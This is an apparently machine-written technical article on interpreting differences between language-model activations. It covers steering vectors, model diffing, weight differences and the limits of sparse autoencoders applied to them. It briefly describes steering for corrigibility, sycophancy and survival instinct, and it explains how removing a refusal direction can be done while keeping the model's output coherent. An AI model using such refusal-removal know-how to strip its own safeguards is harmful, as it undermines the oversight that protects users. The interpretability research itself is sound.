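# Interpreting Differences Between Model States with Tools Built for Single States

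## What kinds of difference are there, and which tools are used to read them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A large language model computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text at each stage of processing. Much of the field consists of methods for turning these lists into something a person can read, such as a few named concepts or a few words from the model's vocabulary.

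These methods mostly take one list at a time, but researchers often want to explain a difference, such as how a model's internal state when it flatters a user differs from its state when it disagrees, or what a further round of training changed. The obvious approach is to subtract one list from the other and apply the same tools to the result. Whether this works depends on which lists were subtracted and what the tools assume about their input.

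### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as follows, leaving out normalisation:

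$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. The vector at layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and token position is called an activation, or state, and has $d$ entries, typically a few thousand.

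Single entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything on their own. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction $\phi_i$ in activation space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of these directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, and adding more of a direction makes the model act as if the concept were more present. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, but it has known counterexamples, such as days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Most work relies on the weak form, that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim means little until one specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the test data.

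The best-known early evidence for the hypothesis came from differences between word vectors. In an older kind of language model, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though subtraction had removed royalty and left gender.

### Four kinds of difference

**Contrastive activation means.** Here the model stays the same and the text changes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked with multiple-choice questions. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The researchers wrote out each question twice, once followed by the letter that shows the behaviour of interest (in this case corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction) and once by the other letter. They recorded the activation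 $a_L$ at the letter in layer $L$ and averaged the differences over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \right]$$

Both versions contain the same question $p$, so much of what the question contributes should cancel. The letters do not cancel within a pair, because one version ends in "A" and the other in "B". To address this, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), who built their vectors the same way in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, randomised which letter stood for the behaviour. The vector $v$ is a steering vector. Adding a positive multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes its answer should give more of the behaviour, and adding a negative multiple should give less.

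The prompts do not have to be paired. A refusal vector, for example, is the mean activation on requests the model refuses minus the mean on requests it carries out.

**In-context task vectors.** Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually continue with "slow", having picked up the task from the examples. This ability is called in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected a set $P_t$ of such prompts for a task $t$ and averaged the activation at the last token:

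$$\bar{h}^{\,t}_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

They then added this average to the activation on a prompt with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time.

An in-context task vector is an average of states, computed without subtraction. It acts like a difference only when it is added to an activation, which it then shifts as a steering vector would. It can also be used as a state. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the activation at the final arrow of a prompt that held the examples and a dummy query, and used it to replace the activation at the arrow in a prompt that held only the real query.

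The distinction matters for reading the vector because activations have a default component that is present whatever the input. Subtraction removes this component from a steering vector, whereas averaging leaves it in an in-context task vector. Even so, the average is not an ordinary activation. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) average over the arrow tokens of many prompts in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, and they point out that the result combines several residual streams and represents no single one of them.

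Todd and colleagues also built a related vector, called a function vector, by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) that they had found to matter most for in-context learning. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) turns the same kind of average into a true difference by subtracting an estimate of what each head contributes at the same token in ordinary text.

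**Activation differences between models.** This time the text stays the same and the model changes. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, sycophancy among them, arise at this stage. To see what it did, one can run the same text through the original (base) model and the fine-tuned one and subtract at each layer $\ell$ and token position $j$:

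$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to several models, including one fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false facts about baking cakes. The fine-tuned model and the original both process 10,000 samples of general training text with no special connection to baking. Averaging $\delta$ over the samples, separately for each of the first five token positions, gives vectors that may show how the baking documents changed the model.

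Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's makes sense because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so the entries of the two activations still largely correspond. For two unrelated models, the subtraction would be meaningless, or impossible if their activations had different lengths. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries with a separate decoder for each model, do not need the subtraction. Comparing the insides of two models in this way is generally called model diffing.

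**Weight differences.** One can also leave text out of it and subtract the parameters themselves. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define

$$\tau_t = \theta^t_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ stands for all the weights of the original model and $\theta^t_{\mathrm{ft}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$. Adding $\lambda\tau_t$ to the original weights gives back the fine-tuned model when $\lambda = 1$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model the other way. In one of their examples they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the weight difference from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

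A weight difference consists of a matrix $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix $W$, with the same shape as $W$, whereas the other three kinds of difference are vectors in activation space. For a given input $x$, the output of $W$ changes by $\Delta W x$. To get a vector in activation space, one must therefore choose an input or decompose $\Delta W$ into directions.

Ilharco and colleagues called $\tau_t$ a "task vector". A year later, Hendel and colleagues used the same term for their activations, noting in a footnote that they were overloading it. Both meanings are still in use. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) and *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) use the term for a difference in weights, as is usual in work on model editing, while *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it for an activation taken from the last arrow of a prompt.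 The two objects have different numbers of entries. The longer names "in-context task vector" and "weight difference" distinguish them.

### Tools for reading a single state

**The sparse autoencoder.** If activations are sums of directions, one would like a list of the directions and, for each activation, the amounts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both from data. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the standard equations for an activation $x$:

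$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row for each of the $M$ latents, which are the entries of the dictionary. The dot product of a row with $x$, plus that latent's entry in the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, gives a raw score, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a coefficient. In Gemma Scope, $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, raw scores of 3, 0.4 and −2 become 3, 0 and 0. Coefficients are therefore never negative, and most are zero.

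The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's coefficient, sums the results and adds the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The reconstruction error is $x$ minus this output.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million directions, far more than the activation has dimensions, so the same vector can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Training favours sums with few terms. It minimises

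$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the second term counts the active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. The $x$ in this expression is always an activation from running text. Differences play no part in the training.

The decoder bias is added to every reconstruction, whichever latents are active, so it can represent what activations have in common while the latents represent what varies. The encoder bias raises or lowers each latent's score, which sets how large the input's component along the encoder row must be before the latent activates.

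The two are also linked. During training Lieberum and colleagues subtracted $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ from the activation before encoding it, and afterwards they folded that step into the encoder. If $b$ is the encoder bias used in training, then

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + (b - W_{\mathrm{enc}} b_{\mathrm{dec}})$$

and the bracket on the right is the $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ of the released SAE. A correction for the typical activation is thus built into it. Mayne and colleagues checked this on one of the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that the encoder bias offsets the default component, which leaves the average raw score close to zero.

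People or other language models label each latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what those texts share. A well-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE reading of an activation is then a short list of these labels, each with a coefficient.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the underlying hypothesis into two parts: that activations are sums of directions, and that a linear readout can recover how much of each direction is present. An SAE requires only the first part, since its decoder is linear apart from the constant, but $\sigma$ makes its encoder nonlinear.

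**The logit lens.** At the end of its computation a language model multiplies the last activation by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, in use since 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

In practice the model's final normalisation usually comes first. The reading is the list of highest-scoring tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B: the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and climb to first place by the last layer. The method needs no training, but it takes for granted that a middle layer encodes things in the format the output matrix expects, which is often only roughly true. (A newer variant, the J-lens, first maps the vector to the last layer with an averaged Jacobian.)

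A **Patchscope** uses the model itself to put a vector into words. The researcher takes a vector from one run of the model and inserts it into another run, in place of the activation at a chosen layer and position. The second prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the vector is inserted at the question mark. If the model continues the pattern, its next token names what the vector represents. *Patchscopes* (2024) presents this as a general framework in which the researcher can choose the prompt, position, layer and even model, and the logit lens is one special case. Barez and colleagues point out that an inserted vector can put the model into a condition that never occurred in training, and its answer may then distort what the vector represented.

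Researchers already use these tools on differences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* applies the logit lens to the averaged difference between two models just as it would to a state. Before applying Patchscope, it multiplies the difference by a factor $\lambda$, which a language model searches for, because a difference has no natural size when used in place of an activation.

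Tools built for single activations can also be run on differences. A steering vector, or the difference between two models' activations, has $d$ entries and lies in the same space as any activation, as do the directions one can extract from many weight matrices. The encoder will multiply such a vector by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and return coefficients, the logit lens will rank the whole vocabulary, and a Patchscope prompt will produce a next token. All of this would also happen with a vector of random numbers, and a list of latents or tokens does not show whether it describes the difference or only the tool's response to an input it was never meant for. The question is when such a reading is sound, and how anyone could tell.

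## When does a difference inherit the decomposition of the two states?

For any SAE, an activation equals its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error:

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

Here $b$ is the constant decoder bias, the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ lists the coefficients. Now take two states from the same layer of the same model, write the equation once for each and subtract:

$$h_1 - h_2 = D(z_1 - z_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

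The constant cancels because both states contain it. The rest looks like an SAE reading with $z_1 - z_2$ as its coefficients, though no ordinary SAE could produce it. Any latent that was more active on the second state has a negative coefficient. If each state has $k$ active latents, the difference can have up to $2k$, because the two sets need not overlap. A latent that was equally active on both states cancels, which is much of the appeal of working with differences. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on the fact that only the concepts that vary between two texts appear in the difference. There is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel.

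This equation holds for every SAE, even one with random weights, because $e$ is whatever the other two terms leave over. The equation holding is therefore not evidence that $z_1 - z_2$ is a good description, which depends on how large the errors are and whether the coefficients correspond to something in the model.

A steering vector averages many such differences. Each term averages separately, so the steering vector's coefficients are the average of $z_1 - z_2$ over the pairs. An in-context task vector is also an average, but it keeps $b$ and its coefficients stay non-negative. Both averages usually involve more latents than a single prompt does, because each prompt can add new ones.

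### Encoding before and after subtraction

Decoding $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately and subtracting the results gives $D(z_1 - z_2)$, because the constant cancels. The encoder does not preserve subtraction, for two reasons. First, its raw scores are $W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, so subtracting the scores of two states gives $W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_1 - h_2)$, but the score of the subtracted vector is $W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_1 - h_2) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. Second, the encoder sets negative scores to zero. Subtracting a score of 5 from a score of 3 gives −2, but a ReLU, which is a JumpReLU with a threshold of zero, turns −2 into 0.

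"Encode, then subtract" and "subtract, then encode" are therefore different procedures, and a small example shows how far apart their answers can be. Suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has three latents:

$$b = (0,0,10), \quad d_1 = (1,0,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.8,\,0.6,\,0), \quad d_3 = (0,0,-1)$$

The coefficient of latent $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot (h - b))$. State A is $b$, so no latent is active. State B is $b + 2d_1 = (2,0,10)$.

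| Input | Vector | Raw scores | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (2, 0, 10) | (2, −1.6, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| A − B | (−2, 0, 0) | (−2, 1.6, 10) | (0, 1.6, 10) |
| B − A | (2, 0, 0) | (2, −1.6, 10) | (2, 0, 10) |
| Zero vector | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 10) |

Encoding the states separately and then subtracting gives (0, 0, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (−2, 0, 0). This is the true difference, since A lacks the two units of $d_1$ that B has. Encoding A − B directly gives (0, 1.6, 10). Latent 1, the only one that changed, is zero in this result, and the two active latents were inactive on both states.

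The two wrong entries have different causes. Latent 3 is active because the encoder subtracts $b$ from its input. Since $b$ cancels in A − B, the subtraction leaves a large component along $-b$, which is where $d_3$ points. The zero vector gets the same 10 on latent 3. Latent 2 is active because $d_2$ has a cosine of −0.8 with $d_1$, so a move away from $d_1$ is partly a move towards $d_2$. Adding $b$ back before encoding gives (0, 1.6, 0), which corrects latent 3 but not latent 2. Multiplying A − B by 100 gives (0, 160, 10), so both errors remain.

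Checking the reconstruction might not reveal the problem. Decoding (0, 1.6, 10) gives (−1.28, 0.96, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A − B even though it comes entirely from the wrong latents. Mayne and colleagues found both faults when they put a real steering vector through an SAE whose dictionary contains two latents with a cosine similarity of −0.82.

Encoding first works perfectly here because A and B consist of nothing but the constant and the dictionary's own directions. For real activations, a valid decomposition of the difference needs five things:

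1. The same constant and the same directions describe both states.
2. Coefficients can be negative.
3. Only one sparse combination of directions fits.
4. The errors are small beside the difference.
5. The concept is a straight direction in activation space.

### A shared constant

Subtraction removes what two states have in common, even when we don't know what that is. For example, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and made six copies of each, ending in the other six days. In Llama-3.1-8B, the seven days lie roughly on a circle. Across excerpts, the activations for any one day had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting each excerpt's mean over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters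 appeared.

About seven eighths of the variance came from a shift that the preceding text caused equally in all seven days. The remaining eighth depends on the combination of text and day, and comparing matched prompts does not remove it.

A difference also doesn't depend on the choice of origin. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers a change of coordinates $h' = Ah + t$. A difference $v$ becomes $Av$, and the shift $t$ has no effect on it. A dictionary can describe the shifted activations with the same coefficients, but only if its biases change to absorb $t$. An encoder, unlike a difference, is therefore tied to one origin, and this mismatch switched on latent 3 in the example.

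It might seem natural to put the origin at the zero vector. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue against this, because typical activations lie far from zero and the typical level of most behaviours is not "none". They measure the strength of a concept with direction $r$ from a reference point $v_0$:

$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot (v - v_0)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

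For two activations, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ equals $r \cdot (v_1 - v_2)/\lVert r \rVert^2$ because $v_0$ cancels. The difference therefore shows how much more refusal one state contains than the other, but not how much either contains.

The reference point matters when someone uses the vector to remove a concept. Let $r$ be a refusal vector, and suppose that, measured from the zero vector, accepted requests average 7 along $r$ and refused ones average 8. Setting the value to 0 then moves an average accepted request seven times as far as the gap between accepting and refusing. Setting it to 7 removes refusal. When Marshall and colleagues set the value to zero in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, the model produced nonsense. When they used the mean of the accepted requests as the reference point, the model wrote coherent text.

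Similarly, subtracting the same vector from every output token vector leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so these probabilities do not determine an origin. A contrast such as male versus female does not need an origin because it is a difference, but a concept with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, needs one. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) fixes an origin to represent such concepts as vectors.

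Two states from different models may share neither the constant nor the directions. The difference is then

$$h_1 - h_2 = (b_1 - b_2) + D_1 z_1 - D_2 z_2 + (e_1 - e_2)$$

and a latent can leave a trace in it without changing its coefficient. If fine-tuning turns a latent's direction by 10 degrees, and the latent has a coefficient of 20 on both states, the difference contains a vector about 3.5 units long where $z_1 - z_2$ has a zero.

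### Negative coefficients

Swapping the two states should flip the sign of every coefficient and change nothing else. An ordinary encoder cannot do this because its outputs are never negative. In the table, A − B and B − A activate different latents, as though they were about different subjects.

Allowing negative coefficients raises a further problem, which Mayne and colleagues discuss. If we add a fourth latent to the example, with direction $d_4 = (-1,0,0)$, opposite to $d_1$, then A − B is both $-2d_1$ and $2d_4$. Which description fits depends on the state to which we add the vector. The vector lowers latent 1 if latent 1 is active, and raises latent 4 if latent 1 is already at zero. If the two latents have different effects later in the model, the same vector may change behaviour in different ways.

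Mayne and colleagues call an interpretation "global" if it holds for every activation to which one might add the vector, and "local" if it holds only for some. They raise the possibility that steering vectors have only local interpretations. Encoding the two states and then subtracting gives the local interpretation for the prompts the vector came from. It shows whether latent 1 went down or latent 4 went up on those prompts, but not on the prompts where someone later uses the vector.

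### How many sparse codes fit

A dictionary with more latents than dimensions allows more than one code for the same vector, and opposite latents are an extreme case of this. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad examine when the sparsest of these codes is unique.

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) proves, by subtracting two codes, that a vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active latents if $2k < \mathrm{spark}(D)$. The spark of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active latents, give the same vector. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the directions on which the codes differ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least $\mathrm{spark}(D)$ of them. But $z - z'$ has at most $2k$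 non-zero entries, which is fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)$, so two such codes cannot exist.

Nobody can compute the spark of a typical SAE dictionary, because that would mean checking an astronomical number of subsets. A bound by Donoho and Elad, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents, uses a quantity that is easy to compute. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, and a code with $k$ active latents is unique if

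$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

For the difference between two states with $k$ active latents each, $2k$ takes the place of $k$:

$$2k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The pair of latents at −0.82 means $\mu$ is at least 0.82 for that dictionary. The right-hand side is therefore at most 1.11, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for a single active latent. A difference between two states with one active latent each falls outside the guarantee unless both states use the same latent. The SAE Mayne and colleagues used averages 173 active latents per token.

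A better dictionary of the same size would not extend the guarantee to 173. This one has 16,384 directions, but activations in Gemma 2 2B have only 2,304 entries, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, puts $\mu$ at 0.019 or more. Even at 0.019, the guarantee covers at most 26 active latents, or 13 per state for a difference.

A code that fails this test can still be unique, because coherence is a worst-case measure. One pair of latents with similar directions raises it for the whole dictionary, even if the two are never active together. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, introduces a cumulative version that adds up one direction's overlaps with several others, but it still takes the worst case in the dictionary. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* describes the spark condition as sharp and generally much stronger than the coherence condition.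 If every set of 2,304 directions were linearly independent, as random directions would be, the spark would be 2,305. Codes with up to 1,152 active latents would then be unique, which allows 576 per state for a difference. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the usual SAE model imposes no such condition, so a given trained dictionary may or may not meet it.

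The spark condition also applies only to exact solutions, and SAE reconstructions are never exact. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that noise makes the search for sparse codes unstable in general, and that stability requires both enough sparsity and a favourable dictionary. In the close pair, replacing one unit of a latent's negative direction with 0.82 units of its near-opposite leaves a squared error of only $1 - 0.82^2$, or about 33%, of that part's squared length. If the reconstruction error is already about that large, we cannot tell from a good fit which of the two descriptions is right.

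These limits apply mainly when one has only the difference and looks for a sparse code that fits it. Encoding the two states before subtracting them requires uniqueness at $k$ instead of $2k$, and it preserves which latents were active in each state.

Any vector with 2,304 entries is an exact combination of at most 2,304 directions from a dictionary that spans the space. A steering vector averaged over hundreds of pairs could easily have more non-zero coefficients than that in its true decomposition, in which case the sparsest exact code cannot be the true one. Many of those coefficients would be tiny, so the largest might still come out right, but sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this.

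### Errors beside a small difference

Suppose each of two states has a squared norm of 100, of which the SAE leaves 10 unexplained. It therefore explains 90% of each state's squared norm, which is decent by the usual standard. Suppose also that the prompts are well matched, so that $D(z_1 - z_2)$, the part of the difference that the dictionary captures, has a squared norm of only 4. If the errors are independent and average to zero, their squared norms add when we subtract the states, so the error in the difference has a squared norm of 20. This is five times that of the captured part, so the SAE explains only about a sixth of the difference.

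Errors on similar prompts may well resemble each other. If $\rho$ is the cosine between them, then

$$\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert^2 = 10 + 10 - 2\,e_1 \cdot e_2 = 20(1 - \rho)$$

and $\rho$ has to exceed 0.8 before the error is even smaller than the 4. An SAE's reconstruction score on single activations gives no hint of whether it does.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the random part of the error. If the errors are independent and have a mean of zero, their average over $N$ pairs has a squared norm of $20/N$. Mayne and colleagues had 290 pairs in their training set, which would reduce the 20 to 0.07, less than 2% of the 4.

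SAE errors are partly predictable from the activations, though. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map, with a constant term, from an activation to its reconstruction error for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On about 97,000 held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. They interpret this to mean that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

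This has a direct consequence for steering vectors. Write the error as

$$e = Bh + c + \varepsilon$$

where $B$ and $c$ are the fitted map and $\varepsilon$ is the rest. On subtraction $c$ cancels. On averaging, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, provided it has the same mean on the positive and the negative prompts. What remains is $Bv$, where $v$ is the steering vector, and it remains however many pairs one adds.

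The lasting error thus depends on the steering vector, not on the much larger states. If the SAE covers the part of activation space where $v$ lies, $Bv$ is small, and the reading of the average can be far better than that of any single pair. But if $v$ lies in a subspace that the SAE has missed, $Bv$ is nearly equal to $v$, and the reading omits most of the vector's content.

The proviso about $\varepsilon$ also matters, because the mean of $\varepsilon$ may differ between the two sets of prompts, for instance if the SAE reconstructs refusals less well than ordinary answers. Averaging does not remove this difference either. A larger dictionary may not help much. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that, for a fixed number of active latents, the share of variance in $\varepsilon$ stayed roughly constant in middle layers as the dictionaries grew.

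The quantity to look at is therefore the error that is left after averaging, relative to the difference itself:

$$\frac{\lVert \overline{e_1 - e_2} \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Anyone who has encoded both sets of prompts can compute the reconstruction error of the difference with almost no extra work. A low error means that the dictionary reproduces the difference, but the coefficients may still be wrong, since several codes may fit equally well.

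### Concepts that lie on a curve

A mean difference can represent a concept only if the concept's direction is the same in every pair. Days of the week do not meet this condition because they lie on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together.

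Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle. The researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, the difference between consecutive days has length $2r\sin(\pi/7)$, about $0.87r$. Its direction turns by 51 degrees with each day, so the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, or nearly opposite. The seven steps add up to zero, so a steering vector for "one day later" averaged over all seven days would also be zero, even though each pair of consecutive days clearly differs.

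Subtracting one day's representation from another's still works. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes a version of the linear representation hypothesis that requires only that all such differences lie in a shared subspace, and here they lie in a plane. An SAE is likely to cover that plane with several latents, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues found by clustering latents with similar directions. The difference between two days is then a combination of latents from this cluster that varies with the pair of days.

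They also found that "very early" on a given day moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues tested in Llama-3.1-8B whether the circle is a continuous scale of time, so that half of the Monday-to-Tuesday vector would mean half a day, and found that it is not. Days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Subtraction did find a separate direction for time of day. A push of the same length along the late-minus-early difference, with the part inside the weekday plane removed, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

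The weekdays looked more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Small changes to the activation had little effect on later layers when it was close to one of the days, and much more when it was between days. Separate states are easier for a dictionary to handle. If it had one latent per day, Tuesday minus Monday would be a positive coefficient on one latent and a negative coefficient on another. Scaling the difference is less safe, because adding half of it to Monday leads to a region that natural text does not systematically occupy. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, behave the same way.

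## What happens when a steering vector is put through a sparse autoencoder?

By 2024 researchers had begun putting steering vectors through SAEs. Some of the latents the SAEs returned matched the behaviour, others seemed unrelated to it, and the reconstructed vectors often steered worse than the originals. Mayne and colleagues investigated why, using corrigibility as their main case.

They took a public dataset of 340 prompt pairs, built steering vectors for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B from 290 of them, and tested the vectors on the other 50. They scored each vector by how much the model's preference for the corrigible answer rose with each unit of the vector added. This slope was highest at layer 14, so they used that layer's vector and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for the same layer. The vector clearly carried information about corrigibility, so a good interpretation should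 have reflected some of it.

### The zero-vector test

Their check was to encode a vector of zeros as well. It contains nothing, so any latent that responds to it does so because of the encoder bias. These are the five strongest latents for the steering vector, with the zero vector beside them:

| Latent | Steering vector | Zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
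| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

Four of the five strongest SAE features for the corrigibility steering vector are also among the five strongest for the zero vector, so anyone who looked up the labels of features 4888 and 15603 would have learned about the SAE rather than about corrigibility.

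Both inputs get the same encoder bias, so the last column shows what the steering vector itself contributed. By that measure latent 12695 comes first of the five, and Mayne and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the decomposition reflects only the bias. But subtracting the zero vector's coefficients is not a full repair, because the bias can also hide latents. One with an encoder bias of −20 stays at zero even if the steering vector contributes 15. (They give the encoder bias of latent 4888 as 86.20. A zero vector should return exactly that number, and they do not explain why it returned 89.06.)

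The encoder bias dominates because the steering vector is short. Mayne and colleagues measured layer-14 activations over 200,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the steering vector was shorter than all of them. Its short length makes its dot products with the encoder rows small, while the bias stays the same size.

Stretching the steering vector to a normal length doesn't fix the problem, because the vector lacks the default component. On ordinary text, activations have a large negative component along the encoder row of latent 4888, and the bias of about 86 brings the raw score back to around zero. Subtracting the two sets of prompts removed that component from the steering vector, which contributes about +6 instead. Stretching can't make this contribution negative. A tenfold stretch would raise it to about 60 and the latent's coefficient to about 149.

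Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Latents 4888 and 15603 were the top two every time. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all seven vectors went through the same SAE with the same biases, and almost any short vector would have produced those two latents. Some lower-ranked latents did differ between behaviours. For myopic reward, a preference for smaller but earlier rewards, latent 4107 ranked third with an activation of 28.95. It is not in the zero vector's top five, so the steering vector contributed at least 18 of that activation.

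### Latents that went down

The second fault would remain even if the SAE had no bias. Of the latents that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. We would expect about half, because the choice of which answer to call positive is arbitrary. The proportion is similar among the 100 latents with the largest average changes, of which between 44 (for survival instinct) and 58 (for corrigibility) decreased. An encoder with non-negative outputs cannot represent any of these changes as decreases.

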